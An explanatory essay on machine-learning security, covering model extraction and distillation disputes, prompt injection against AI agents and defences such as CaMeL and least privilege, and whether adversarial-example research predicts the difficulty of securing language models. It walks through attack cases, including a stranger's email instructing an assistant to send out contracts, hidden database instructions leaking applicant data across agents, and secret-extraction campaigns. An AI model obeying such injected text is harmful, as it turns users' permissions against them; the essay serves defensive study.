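Tramèr and colleagues tried this on Amazon's service, using models they had trained in their own accounts. One took 650 queries and 70 seconds to copy, and another took 1,485 queries and 149 seconds. Both copies agreed with the original on every input tested. Decision trees don't give linear equations, but the confidence value often identifies which path an input took through the tree. The researchers used this to copy two trees on another service, BigML, with 1,150 and 4,013 queries. Neural networks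 can take many more queries. *Attacking Machine Learning models as part of a cyber kill chain* (2017) gives an average of 54,100 for an exact copy of a network with 20 hidden units, and adds that an attacker may not want an exact copy, since some companies retune their models daily.

The obvious defence, returning only the predicted class, slowed copying but did not prevent it. Tramèr and colleagues copied models defended this way by extending Lowd and Meek's method for mapping a spam filter. For several kinds of model, their copies still matched the target on more than 99 per cent of inputs, but they needed up to 100 times as many queries as when the target gave more detailed answers.

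### One layer of a production model

Nobody can solve for billions of parameters in this way, but part of a language model is still linear. Its last layer multiplies an internal list of H numbers, h, by a matrix W to produce a score for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary:

z = W·h

V is much larger than H. If someone collects 5,000 different score lists from Llama 3 8B, whose H is 4,096, only 4,096 will be linearly independent, and the rest will be combinations of those. Counting the independent lists therefore reveals the model's internal width. The lists also determine W up to an unknown H × H matrix. That matrix stays unknown because rewriting h in different coordinates and adjusting W to match leaves every score unchanged.

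Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this on commercial models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. The interfaces didn't return complete score lists, but the researchers could reconstruct them from what was returned. For less than $20, they recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its final layer would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google then restricted their interfaces. The attack recovers only the final layer because the earlier ones aren't linear, so it reveals confidential details but doesn't come close to producing a working copy.

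### Training a rival on the answers

A competitor can copy a model's abilities without its parameters through distillation, which trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Tramèr and colleagues defined a successful copy as one that agrees with the original on nearly every input. Agreement is the wrong measure of success for distillation, because a student can acquire much of the teacher's ability while wording most of its answers differently.

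Developers routinely distil their own models, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges, but the dispute is about distilling another company's models. In February 2026, OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models, in a memo to a congressional committee that Reuters saw and The News reported. According to Just Security, OpenAI told the committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically and had evaded OpenAI's access restrictions. Later that month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

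Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, makes much larger claims:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges counted by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

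The totals cover different periods, so they aren't directly comparable. DeepSeek's daily traffic was more than three times Moonshot's. Anthropic also accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly passing their own customers' requests to Claude and saving the answers for training. If so, those customers' confidential data reached a company they didn't know they were dealing with.

Outsiders can't check these counts or who was behind the accounts, and there is little documentation of the accused companies' side. When Chen and Zhang (2026) reported an earlier version of the accusation in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Alibaba had not replied to their newspaper, the Chinese state-run Global Times. The article quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who called the claims an attempt to hold back China's progress. SenseTime is also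 on Anthropic's September list.

Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, gave a more specific reply in July, after American officials claimed that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had copied Anthropic's Fable 5. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes his sarcastic remark that Fable had come out only 15 days before K3. This is a good objection to the claim about Fable, but it doesn't answer Anthropic's own accusations, which go back to February and mainly concern its older Opus models.

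Shen also cites experts who point out that a model's output isn't copyrighted, and that distillation is therefore not theft of intellectual property even if it happened. Anthropic's complaint rests largely on fake accounts, stolen payment details and broken terms of service. Anthropic has to rely on these because AI companies defend their own training on copyrighted books as fair use, and could hardly argue that learning from someone else's text is wrong in itself.

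The most valuable material for distillation is the model's reasoning before its answer. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* suggests that Google stopped showing users Gemini's reasoning because it feared distillation. Claude now gives only a summary of its reasoning. According to a Chinese news report, *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a student model trained on full reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 per cent on a coding benchmark in Anthropic's tests, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8 per cent. The report doesn't give the student's score before this training, so the figures show that it learned less from summaries but not whether it learned anything from them.

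When developers hide a model's reasoning, others try to extract it. Anthropic describes one company that sent over 12,000 test requests, each trying a different technique, and then built a larger campaign on the few that worked. Anthropic responded with identity checks, classifiers that block such requests, and limits on how new accounts can edit earlier parts of a conversation. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that the company's new methods have cut the amount of data harvested by 90 to 99 per cent, though the company can count only the harvesting it detects. Attackers can also switch to other models. Anthropic reports that when safeguards on Fable spoiled Zhipu's attempt to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills, Zhipu's staff switched to the older Opus 4.6 and to another American company's best model because they judged the safeguards there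 to be weaker.

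## Prompt injection and protecting the system around the model

Identity checks and account limits protect a model without making it harder to fool. Email providers have used similar measures for much longer. The word-weighing filters that spammers learned to evade were only one part of the defence against spam. From the late 1990s, mail servers also checked shared blocklists of addresses known for sending spam. Sender authentication followed in the 2000s. A domain's owner publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail, or signs each message cryptographically, so the receiving server can detect a forged sender. A spammer can still register a new domain and sign its mail correctly, but providers can track that domain and reject its mail once it has a bad reputation.

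None of these checks depends on the wording of a message, so rewording it doesn't help the spammer. Some of the most effective action against spam targeted the machines behind it rather than the messages. In November 2008, internet providers cut off McColo, an American hosting company whose machines controlled several large spam networks. Worldwide spam fell by more than half within days, though it recovered over the following months.

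The equivalent lesson for language models is that the model shouldn't be the only barrier between an attacker and something valuable. This matters most for agents, which can send, buy and delete things, and for prompt injection, an attack that turns those abilities against the user.

### From a translation trick to hidden instructions

In September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3 was told to translate a sentence but followed an instruction inside it instead. The next day, the software developer Simon Willison named the problem in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022). He pointed out that companies were building products by pasting other people's text into a fixed prompt, so anyone who supplied the text could change what the product did. Within days, Twitter users had taken over a recruitment company's bot, which used GPT-3 to reply to posts about remote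 work, and made it post a threat against the American president.

In these early cases the attacker was the person typing. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, showed that the attacker does not have to take part in the conversation. When Bing Chat, in the sidebar of Microsoft's browser, read a web page, text invisible to the user could control its answers. Greshake and colleagues also described an email worm, in which an assistant reads an infected message and sends copies of it to other people. They noted that such attacks need much less technical skill than most attacks on neural networks, because the attacker only has to write instructions.

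### Is it like SQL injection?

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an attack on databases. Suppose a website builds a database command by inserting the user name a visitor types. A visitor can type a name that ends the intended command early and adds another, such as one that deletes a table. The standard remedy is a parameterised query, in which the database first receives the command with a placeholder for the name and works out the command's structure. It then fills in the name as a value, so no name can change the structure.

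Willison hoped that language models would get something similar, with one input for instructions and another for data. One version of GPT-3 already had two such inputs, but the model still followed instructions in the data. By April 2023 he thought separating the two would be "extremely difficult, if not impossible" with the models of the time.

Prompt injection is hard to prevent because the developer's instructions, the user's request and any retrieved text all reach the model as a single sequence of tokens. Software can put markers between the parts, and training can teach the model to give some parts priority over others. But the markers are tokens too, and every layer mixes information from all the parts. The model therefore has only a learned tendency to follow the user rather than instructions in retrieved text, and an attacker can look for text that overcomes it.

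In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. David C argues that comparing the two is dangerous because it leads developers to expect a complete fix. A database handles commands and values differently, so engineers can enforce the separation, but a language model only predicts the next token. David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a high-privilege program that someone with lower privileges tricks into misusing its access. Engineers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers a language model "inherently confusable".

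The evidence supports this objection. Another common defence against database attacks is to remove special characters from untrusted text. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this on six models in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*. On structured data such as emails and comments, it cut the success rate of their attacks from 31–43 per cent to at most 3 per cent. But it also damaged web addresses and file paths, which lowered the models' accuracy on harmless questions from 81–85 per cent to 68–72 per cent.

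Prompt injection also differs from SQL injection in that people sometimes want an assistant to follow instructions it finds, as when they ask it to do everything on a to-do list, while nobody wants a database to execute a user name. No redesign of the model would remove this difference.

The comparison is still useful for the system around the model, where engineers can decide the structure of a task before any untrusted text arrives.

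### An email that asks for files

Suppose an assistant can read a user's emails and files and can send either to anyone. The user asks for a summary of the morning's emails. One of them, from a stranger, contains an instruction to send a folder of contracts to an outside address. If the model follows this instruction, it acts with the user's permissions, and the mail server receives an ordinary request from an authorised account.

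Under least privilege, a program gets only the permissions that its current task needs. An assistant that is summarising emails doesn't need to send anything, so the system turns sending off, and an injected instruction to send something fails even if it fools the model. David C recommends that when a model reads text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. The rule came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. If a stranger's email tells the assistant to send the user's contracts, the assistant can't do it, because the stranger doesn't have permission to send them.

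This becomes harder if the user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and both Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The assistant has to read text that other people may have written and then send a file. The system could allow the assistant to send files only to addresses inside the company, but that doesn't help if Bob works elsewhere.

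With user confirmation, the assistant asks the user before it sends anything. If the user wanted only a summary, a request to send contracts would probably surprise them, and they would refuse. But a user who asked to send Bob a document expects the question, and has to notice that the address is wrong. People who answer many such questions also tend to start approving them without reading them.

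How well user confirmation protects against attacks also depends on what the assistant tells the user. Choi and colleagues attacked three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, which by default ask for approval before running a command. Each agent asked before merging a malicious change into a program, but its explanation relied on false data from the attacker, so the change looked safe. A developer could have caught the attack by checking the change separately, though the agent was supposed to save them that work.

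In the third approach, the assistant commits to a plan before it reads any untrusted text. For the summary, the plan is to fetch the emails, summarise them and show the result. It contains no step for sending files, and nothing in an email can add one. For Bob's document, however, the plan has to include sending it. An attacker who has altered the notes can't add a step, but can replace Bob's address with another.

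### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, combines a fixed plan with a check on where each piece of data came from. It builds on a design Willison proposed in 2023, in which one model plans and another reads untrusted text. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains how CaMeL works and the flaw it fixes in his earlier design.

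1. The planning model sees the user's request and a description of the available tools, but no emails or files. It writes a short program:

```
notes   = read_notes("last meeting")
name    = ask_reader("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
address = ask_reader("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
file    = fetch_document(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=file)
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. It stores the notes as a variable, and the planning model never sees them.
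3. A second model, the quarantined one, reads the notes and extracts the name and the address. It can't call any tools, and the program can require its answer to have a certain form, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter attaches tags, called capabilities, to each value. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, they record where the value came from and who may read it. A value computed from the notes is as untrusted as the notes themselves.
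5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy, which is a small piece of code. The policy for sending email might require a recipient the user already trusts. If the address fails the test, the interpreter can block the call or ask the user.

If someone has hidden an instruction in the notes, the quarantined model may well follow it and return the attacker's address. Willison's original design would then have sent the file to that address. CaMeL's policy check should catch this.

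The planning model can still undermine this protection by writing a plan that gives untrusted data too much control. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a test in which the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. The planning model wrote a program with a branch for every tool, so the file's contents could determine which tools ran. The attack succeeded with no policies switched on.

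### Security and completed tasks on AgentDojo

Researchers usually test such systems on *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which simulates an office workspace, a messaging service, a bank and a travel agency. It has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill stored in a file, and a set of attackers' goals, such as sending money to another account. Pairing each task with the goals for its setting gave 629 security tests, and a later version has 949. Fixed code checks whether the attacker's goal was met, for example by looking for a transfer in the simulated account. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

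CaMeL's designers reported that it "effectively solves" the AgentDojo benchmark. According to *The LLMbda Calculus*, only two injections succeeded in their evaluation. In one, the user had told the agent to make a payment by following a document's instructions, a case that CaMeL's threat model excludes. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and AgentDojo's text check wrongly counted the quotation as a successful attack.

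Later tests also found strong security but far fewer completed tasks. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences with an attacker that rewrites its injections after seeing which ones succeed. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall but caused the largest loss of completed tasks on four of the five models. The attacker had only six rounds per target and no information about which defence it faced, so the test was weaker than Kerckhoffs's principle requires.

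Choi and colleagues tried a different kind of attack on GPT-5.2, in which the attacker's text is disguised as trusted data, such as the name of a message's sender. The agent gets no new instructions and carries on with the user's task. The table gives the share of 108 such attacks that succeeded.

| Defence | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 49.1% |
| Detector that screens what the agent reads | 50.0% |
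| Model that compares actions with the user's request | 45.4% |
| Plan fixed in advance (IsolateGPT) | 40.7% |
| Random labels on trusted data fields | 28.7% |
| CaMeL without policies | 25.0% |
| CaMeL with its normal policies | 23.1% |
| Restricted tool permissions (Progent) | 22.2% |
| CaMeL with its strictest tracking | 0.0% |

Ordinary injected instructions rarely worked in the same experiment, even with no defence, though these were ready-made attacks. Fixing the plan in advance helped only a little against false data because the false data did not change the plan. CaMeL's normal version did poorly because a bug dropped the tags when the quarantined model extracted a value. Its strictest version blocked every attack but completed only 36.5 per cent of harmless tasks, compared with 86.5 per cent for the undefended agent. Progent, which limits the tools an agent may use and how it may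 use them, completed 81.4 per cent.

Stronger models seem to lose less from planning in advance. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, ran CaMeL without policies on professional tasks that several agents complete together. CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. These figures don't include the effect of strict data tracking, which probably accounts for much of the loss that Choi and colleagues measured. *ToolFence* (2026) also found CaMeL significantly slower than defences that only change the prompt or filter text.

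Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that individually secure agents may not be secure together. In one test, a coordinating agent got data about job applicants from a database agent, summarised it, and told a messaging agent to send the summary to a colleague. All three agents ran CaMeL, but the coordinator's request to the messaging agent contained the summary, including an instruction hidden in the database. The messaging agent's planner treated the whole request as trusted, so the agent followed the hidden instruction and emailed the applicants' data to the attacker.

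Their remedy is to pass instructions and data between agents separately, so that no planner reads the data. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate was 12.9 per cent without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL in each agent, and zero with the separate channels.

In the same test without CaMeL, ready-made injections succeeded 36.1 per cent of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5 per cent against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's score doesn't show that it would resist an adaptive attacker.

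### Why a secret is easier to protect than an action

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, April 2026) tested how well a system can protect secret information. The researchers put three invented credentials into a model's hidden instructions and had a second model try to extract them, learning from each failure. The attacker was the user, as in the cases from 2022. The researchers ran more than 20,000 attacks across nine configurations, including one with no defence.

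Five of the defences failed almost completely within 300 rounds of ten attacks each. Screening the user's input failed at round 39, and adding security rules to the prompt failed at round 49. Repeating the rules at both ends of the prompt lasted longest, until round 277. The only two configurations with no leaks included an output filter, a piece of ordinary code that blocks any reply containing text from the hidden instructions. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks on these two. (They describe six runs of 5,000 attacks, which would make 30,000.)

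This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the test and the filter both detected leaks by looking for exact copies of the secret. A reply that got past the filter would almost automatically count as safe, even if it gave the secret in another form. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that encoded or reworded secrets could evade both. Most of them work for Swept AI, a company that sells security testing and that they recommend in the paper.

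The remaining configuration used every defence except the output filter. It leaked something in 23 of 5,000 attacks, but its worst score was 0.1, below the 0.3 for revealing even one credential. So this combination also protected the credentials themselves, at least by the paper's measure.

An output filter still has an advantage when the designer knows the secret, because a program can compare every reply with a short list of strings to block and can't be persuaded to make an exception. Better still, the designer can keep the secret out of the prompt. Ordinary software can store a password and use it when the model calls a tool, so the password never reaches the model and the model can't reveal it.

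Actions are harder to check because the same action can be right or wrong depending on the context. Sending a contract to an outside address may be what the user wants in one conversation and theft in another, and the two tool calls can be identical. To tell them apart, the system needs a record of what the user asked for and where the address came from. A designer also can't remove the sending tool from an assistant whose job is to send files.

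The defender can at least watch for repeated failed attempts, as with automated attacks on Constitutional Classifiers. Even the weakest of the five failed defences took nearly 400 attacks to break, and the strongest took more than 2,700. David C advises companies to log what their models read, write and do, so that failed attempts can give an early warning. Like a spam sender's reputation, these logs provide evidence that no single message contains.

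### Pop-ups that look harmless

Agents that browse the web meet untrusted content on almost every page. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested these agents with pop-ups that look like ordinary requests to sign in, confirm that the visitor is human, or allow notifications. Each pop-up has a button that leads to a harmful download or an attacker's page, but the address doesn't appear on the screen. An attack counted as successful if, for example, the agent downloaded the file or typed something into the fake sign-in page.

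Zhang and colleagues tested one agent that sees only screenshots and another that also gets a list of the page's buttons and fields. They let an attacker who knew the defence revise each pop-up for up to ten rounds. The attacks succeeded about 92 per cent of the time against each agent, averaged over the defences.

Adapting the attack made little difference against most defences, because the original pop-ups already succeeded about as often as they did with no defence. The clearest exception was SnapGuard, which examines screenshots. With SnapGuard in place, the original attacks succeeded 15.9 per cent of the time on one agent and 24.3 per cent on the other, but the adapted ones succeeded 80.6 and 78.3 per cent of the time. Both agents used a model with only 8 billion parameters, so the rates may be much lower for leading models.

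Retraining a detector on the attack pages stopped all the original attacks, but it also made the detector flag between 39 and 77 per cent of harmless pop-ups, depending on the agent and the kind of pop-up. Zhang and colleagues didn't report how the retrained detector performed against newly adapted attacks.

A harmful pop-up and a harmless one can look the same on the screen, so a detector that uses only the screen image has little information to tell them apart. The defences in this study examined the page, judged the agent's actions with another model, or changed the agent's instructions. None set a fixed limit on where the agent could download files or enter passwords. A password manager has such a limit, since it fills in a password only on the site it belongs to, however convincing another page looks.

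### Vague requests, tired users and false answers

The measures outside the model work best when the user says exactly what to do, but people often use assistants so that they don't have to spell everything out. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user had left open. With no defence on GPT-4o-mini, the ready-made attack succeeded 87.5 per cent of the time when the user had left the choice of action to a document or web page, and 63.9 and 43.3 per cent in the two more precise categories. Progent and two other defences that restrict the agent's actions kept the attack's success rate at or below 11 per cent in every category. But when the user asks an assistant to do whatever a web page requires, a strict system can block much of the legitimate work along with the attack.

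A system that can't decide whether to allow an action may ask the user, which brings back the problem of people who approve everything. CaMeL's designers acknowledge this risk and note that someone has to write and maintain the policies. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he has trouble thinking such policies through, and points out that even the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged.

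Attacks that change only the model's answer are the hardest to stop. Greshake and colleagues warned in 2023 that injected text could make a model summarise a document wrongly or leave out a source. Suppose the stranger's email makes the assistant falsely report that a supplier has changed its bank account. Restricting the assistant's permissions doesn't help, because it only reads and summarises, as the user asked. It takes no unusual action for the user to confirm, and its plan doesn't change. The user then pays the money into the wrong account.

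Choi and colleagues added policies to CaMeL that extend data tracking to answers. But a policy that blocks every answer based on a stranger's text makes an assistant useless for summarising email. A milder policy could show the user which email each statement came from, though the user would still have to check it. David C suggests that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

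## How far the comparison with adversarial examples holds

CaMeL's designers assumed that attackers will sometimes fool the model, and built the rest of the system to cope with that. In 2024, Carlini gave a talk that helps to explain why someone would start from this assumption. His audience worked on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* warned them that they could repeat the history of his own field. The argument has three premises:

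1. Researchers wrote over 9,000 papers in ten years about small changes to images, and left that narrow problem largely unsolved.
2. Making a language model safe on every input includes a problem at least as hard.
3. For a language model, it is harder to define success and harder to check whether a defence achieves it.

Carlini concludes that researchers who follow the same path should expect the same result or a worse one. His warning applies to accidents as well as attacks, because he treats an attacker as a way of finding the worst case. If someone trying hard can't make a model deceive its user, the model is unlikely to do so by chance. He advises researchers to pick problems they can solve without first solving adversarial examples, and doesn't say that safety is hopeless.

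### Nine thousand papers on one problem

When AutoAttack came out in 2020, progress on CIFAR-10 looked roughly linear, and Carlini recalls that extending the line would have given about 90 per cent robust accuracy by 2024. Instead, the gap between the best model on RobustBench and Bartoldson and colleagues' estimate of human performance shrank by only about a third in those four years. The 2024 model still ranked first in June 2026, which makes the first premise stronger than it was when Carlini gave the talk.

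The plateau is better evidence that the problem is hard than the number of papers is. Many of those papers proposed defences that never worked and tested them too weakly to reveal it, and researchers who work this way can make little progress even on a fairly easy problem. In The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *The Adversarial Mind*, Carlini says that the papers he co-wrote have probably broken more defences for image classifiers than all other papers combined. Checking these defences therefore depended heavily on him and his co-authors.

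In the slides for *A crisis in adversarial machine learning* (2022), Carlini compared the field's record with that of cryptography. The standard cipher AES was "basically perfect" within six years, whereas after more than six years researchers were still publishing image defences that undergraduates could break. The comparison is a little unfair, because a cipher's designer can choose any function that is hard enough to reverse, while a classifier has to match people's judgement of what a picture shows. Carlini also credited researchers with learning how to test defences properly, and named certified robustness on ImageNet as the field's most surprising result.

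Even the record score offers little security against an attacker who can keep trying. In the interview, Carlini says that an attacker who tries four times against a model with 70 per cent robust accuracy will probably succeed once. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 per cent. Each attempt must use a different image, because robust accuracy already counts an image as lost if any attack in the test works on it. Retrying therefore helps a spammer with many pictures to choose from, but not someone who needs one particular picture misclassified.

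### What the perturbation bound was for

Goodfellow and colleagues deliberately kept the image problem narrow. If a photograph shows a cat, a copy in which no pixel has changed by more than a small ε still shows a cat, so a program can check the classifier's answer without a person's help. They chose a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that a solution would carry over to harder ones.

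It had not done so by 2018, according to Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, whose authors include Goodfellow. The best defences improved the chosen measure directly and did not protect against other kinds of change. Meanwhile, many papers had begun to present the bound as a description of real attackers. Gilmer and colleagues found well over fifty that handed the attacker a random image and allowed only a small change to it. They asked which real attackers face such a rule, and compared it with looser ones:

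| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with a change nobody can notice | None found |
| A given input with any change that keeps its content | A pirated broadcast of a boxing match, cropped to get past a copyright filter |
| Anything that seems normal to a person | A television advertisement whose sound triggers a voice assistant |
| Anything that carries a certain content or function | Spam, malware |
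| Anything at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

People watching the pirated match want the attacker to succeed, so they don't mind visible changes to the video. Papers usually gave the example of a stop sign altered subtly so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that knocking the sign over is easier, works in any light and requires no knowledge of machine learning.

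Gilmer and colleagues describe an attack in which the attacker submits unmodified images until the model gets one wrong. Adversarial training can make this attack easier. On RobustBench, Madry's adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network misclassifies about two and a half times as many unmodified images as the ordinarily trained network. Madry's group had also trained a network for handwritten digits that nobody had broken while keeping changes to the image within the limit it was trained to withstand. Gilmer and colleagues broke it with other changes that left the digits readable to people. Changing only the background around each digit reduced the network's accuracy to zero. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle caused an error after a median of six tries, with no access to the network.

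Goodfellow disagreed with part of this in the same paper. In his view, security depends less on the number of errors than on whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them on other models, and gradient attacks find such errors. How much ordinary accuracy to give up for robustness then depends on how often attacks occur. In one comparison, a robust model was worth using only if at least 7.1 per cent of inputs came from attackers using the assumed method.

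Both sides can be right, because the bound served two purposes. It is still a useful test of whether a network's classifications match human perception, and a classifier that fails it has a real defect. But it was mostly wrong as a model of attackers. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) still found it unclear how the usual threat model applied to vision systems in real use.

### When any input will do

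A jailbreak belongs near the bottom of the table, since the user may type anything. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, explain why the bound disappeared. The right label for an image depends on the image, so replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog is not an attack, and researchers needed a limit that kept the label fixed. A rule against giving instructions for a weapon applies whatever the user typed, so there is no label to preserve. (Carlini is one of the four authors, so the paper develops his argument and doesn't confirm it independently.)

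An attacker can even retrain an open language model until it gives dangerous help. This is a real attack, because the attacker wants the help and doesn't care whether the model gets worse at other things. Retraining an image classifier until it fails, by contrast, would prove nothing, because it would only damage the attacker's own copy.

Carlini's suggestion that the language-model problem may be a "strict superset" of the adversarial-example problem is too strong if taken literally, because it would mean that solving the first also solves the second. A multimodal model could refuse every harmful request and still describe a slightly altered image of a cat as guacamole. A model that refuses everything is safe, so the problem is difficult only when the model must also be useful. It then has to separate harmful requests from harmless ones however an attacker words them, which is classification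 under attack with no limit on how the attacker can change the input.

The second premise is therefore an analogy between two classification problems. The analogy is most convincing for an agent that has to correctly interpret whatever it sees, because a misreading can itself do harm. A chatbot that has to withhold a few kinds of information faces a different enough problem that any claim about its difficulty needs separate evidence.

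### Harder to define and harder to check

Rando and colleagues list seven challenges and mark which ones affect each of six research areas. These areas include un-finetunable models, which are open models whose developers try to stop anyone retraining them for harmful purposes, and unlearning, which means removing knowledge from a model that has already been trained.

| Challenge | Jailbreaks | Un-finetunable models | Poisoning and backdoors | Prompt injection | Membership inference | Unlearning |
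|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defining success | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Bounding the attacks | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | ✓ |
| Saying what counts as one piece of data | – | – | ✓ | – | ✓ | ✓ |
| Searching for attacks | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | ✓ |
| Building principled defences | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | ✓ |
| Measuring harm and usefulness | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | ✓ |
| Reproducing results | ✓ | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – |

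The ticks are judgements, and they don't show how serious each challenge is. Every area has a tick for defining success, but the paper says that in prompt injection the attacker's goal is often clear. AgentDojo can use ordinary code to check whether an agent sent the email the attacker wanted, but such code can't determine whether a paragraph about chemistry would help someone build a weapon.

Unlearning shows how a definition can become less precise. Researchers first defined it as making a model indistinguishable from one that had never seen a particular record, and exact methods exist for that. Developers of language models want to remove knowledge of a subject, such as how to make biological weapons, while keeping related biology. That knowledge is spread over many documents, and nobody has a precise test for whether a model still has it.

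Rando and colleagues also describe a circular way to get a perfect score. If a language model judges whether answers are harmful, a defence can run the same judge on its own output and block whatever the judge flags. The defence then passes the test by definition, even if it lets through harmful answers that the judge misses.

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, argue that a useful check on image attacks doesn't carry over to language models. An attack that can change an image without limit should always succeed, so if it fails, the test is faulty. Automated attacks on language models already have no such limit and often fail anyway, so researchers can't tell from a failure whether the model is robust or the attack is weak.

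Later evidence has weakened this third premise in one respect. Schwinn and colleagues expected few outsiders to break published defences for language models, because attacks took so much computation and effort. Later the same year, Nasr and colleagues broke most of the twelve defences they tested, and in 2026 coding agents wrote better attack programs than earlier researchers had. It is therefore getting easier to find out that a defence doesn't work, but it is still hard to confirm that one does, and the judges' mistakes still affect both.

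### Five reasons to expect a better result

After Carlini's talk, a questioner asked whether text might be easier to defend because it has fewer dimensions. An image can have a million continuous values, while a prompt might have a thousand words, each drawn from about 100,000 tokens. Carlini agreed that this could make text a lot easier to defend, but said nobody would know how to tell whether a defence had worked.

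The numbers support the objection only up to a point. There are about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ such prompts, compared with roughly 10¹⁸⁵⁰⁰⁰ versions of a single 224 by 224 colour photograph within the usual bound of 8/255. Both are far too many to check. The difference matters more if attacks work by adding up many tiny effects, as Goodfellow and colleagues argued, because a short text has room for fewer of them. But agents now read long documents and multimodal models take images, and these inputs restore the extra dimensions. Biggio suggests in his lecture that securing a model by itself may help where inputs have few dimensions and attackers face real constraints. Those conditions fit some malware detectors better than they fit a chatbot.

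Another objection is that "never produce this" is a simpler goal than "classify everything correctly". An image classifier has to answer "guacamole" sometimes, because some pictures do show guacamole, but a chatbot never has to explain how to make a nerve agent. Rando and colleagues reply that the same knowledge can take many forms, and that an attacker can split a harmful question into harmless-looking parts. They also liken methods that look for harmful activity inside the model to the image detectors that Carlini and Wagner broke in 2017.

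The case against the comparison has grown stronger. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that language models, unlike image classifiers, give defenders a meaningful output to work with. The attacker needs a usable answer, so a second model can read that answer and block it. Anthropic's newer classifiers held up well in long tests, and image research produced no comparable defense against attackers who could submit any input. The advantage is limited to subjects where developers can describe forbidden answers in advance. Reading the output helps much less when an agent sends a file, because the user may have wanted the file sent.

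Developers can also accept that each part of a system will sometimes fail, and add more layers of defense. Rando and colleagues grant that this protects users, but object that outsiders can't test complicated, secret systems. The objection applies to layers that rely on secrecy, such as a hidden filter. But an assistant without permission to send email can't send it, even if the attacker knows every detail of the system. Limiting permissions also follows Carlini's advice to avoid the superset, because the system no longer needs a model that nobody can fool. So the second premise is weaker for a whole system than for a model alone, though the limits also rule out some tasks.

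Newer models are harder to attack, which some researchers take as a sign that the problem is gradually being solved. Rando and colleagues argue that average resistance has improved much more than resistance to the worst case. Later results fit both claims. Ready-made injections that often worked against GPT-4.1 never worked against GPT-5.5 in tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues. A ready-made attack also never worked against GPT-5 Mini, but an automated search by Nasr and colleagues found attacks that did. Until someone runs an equally strong search against each generation of models, falling success rates for old attacks provide little evidence about the worst case.

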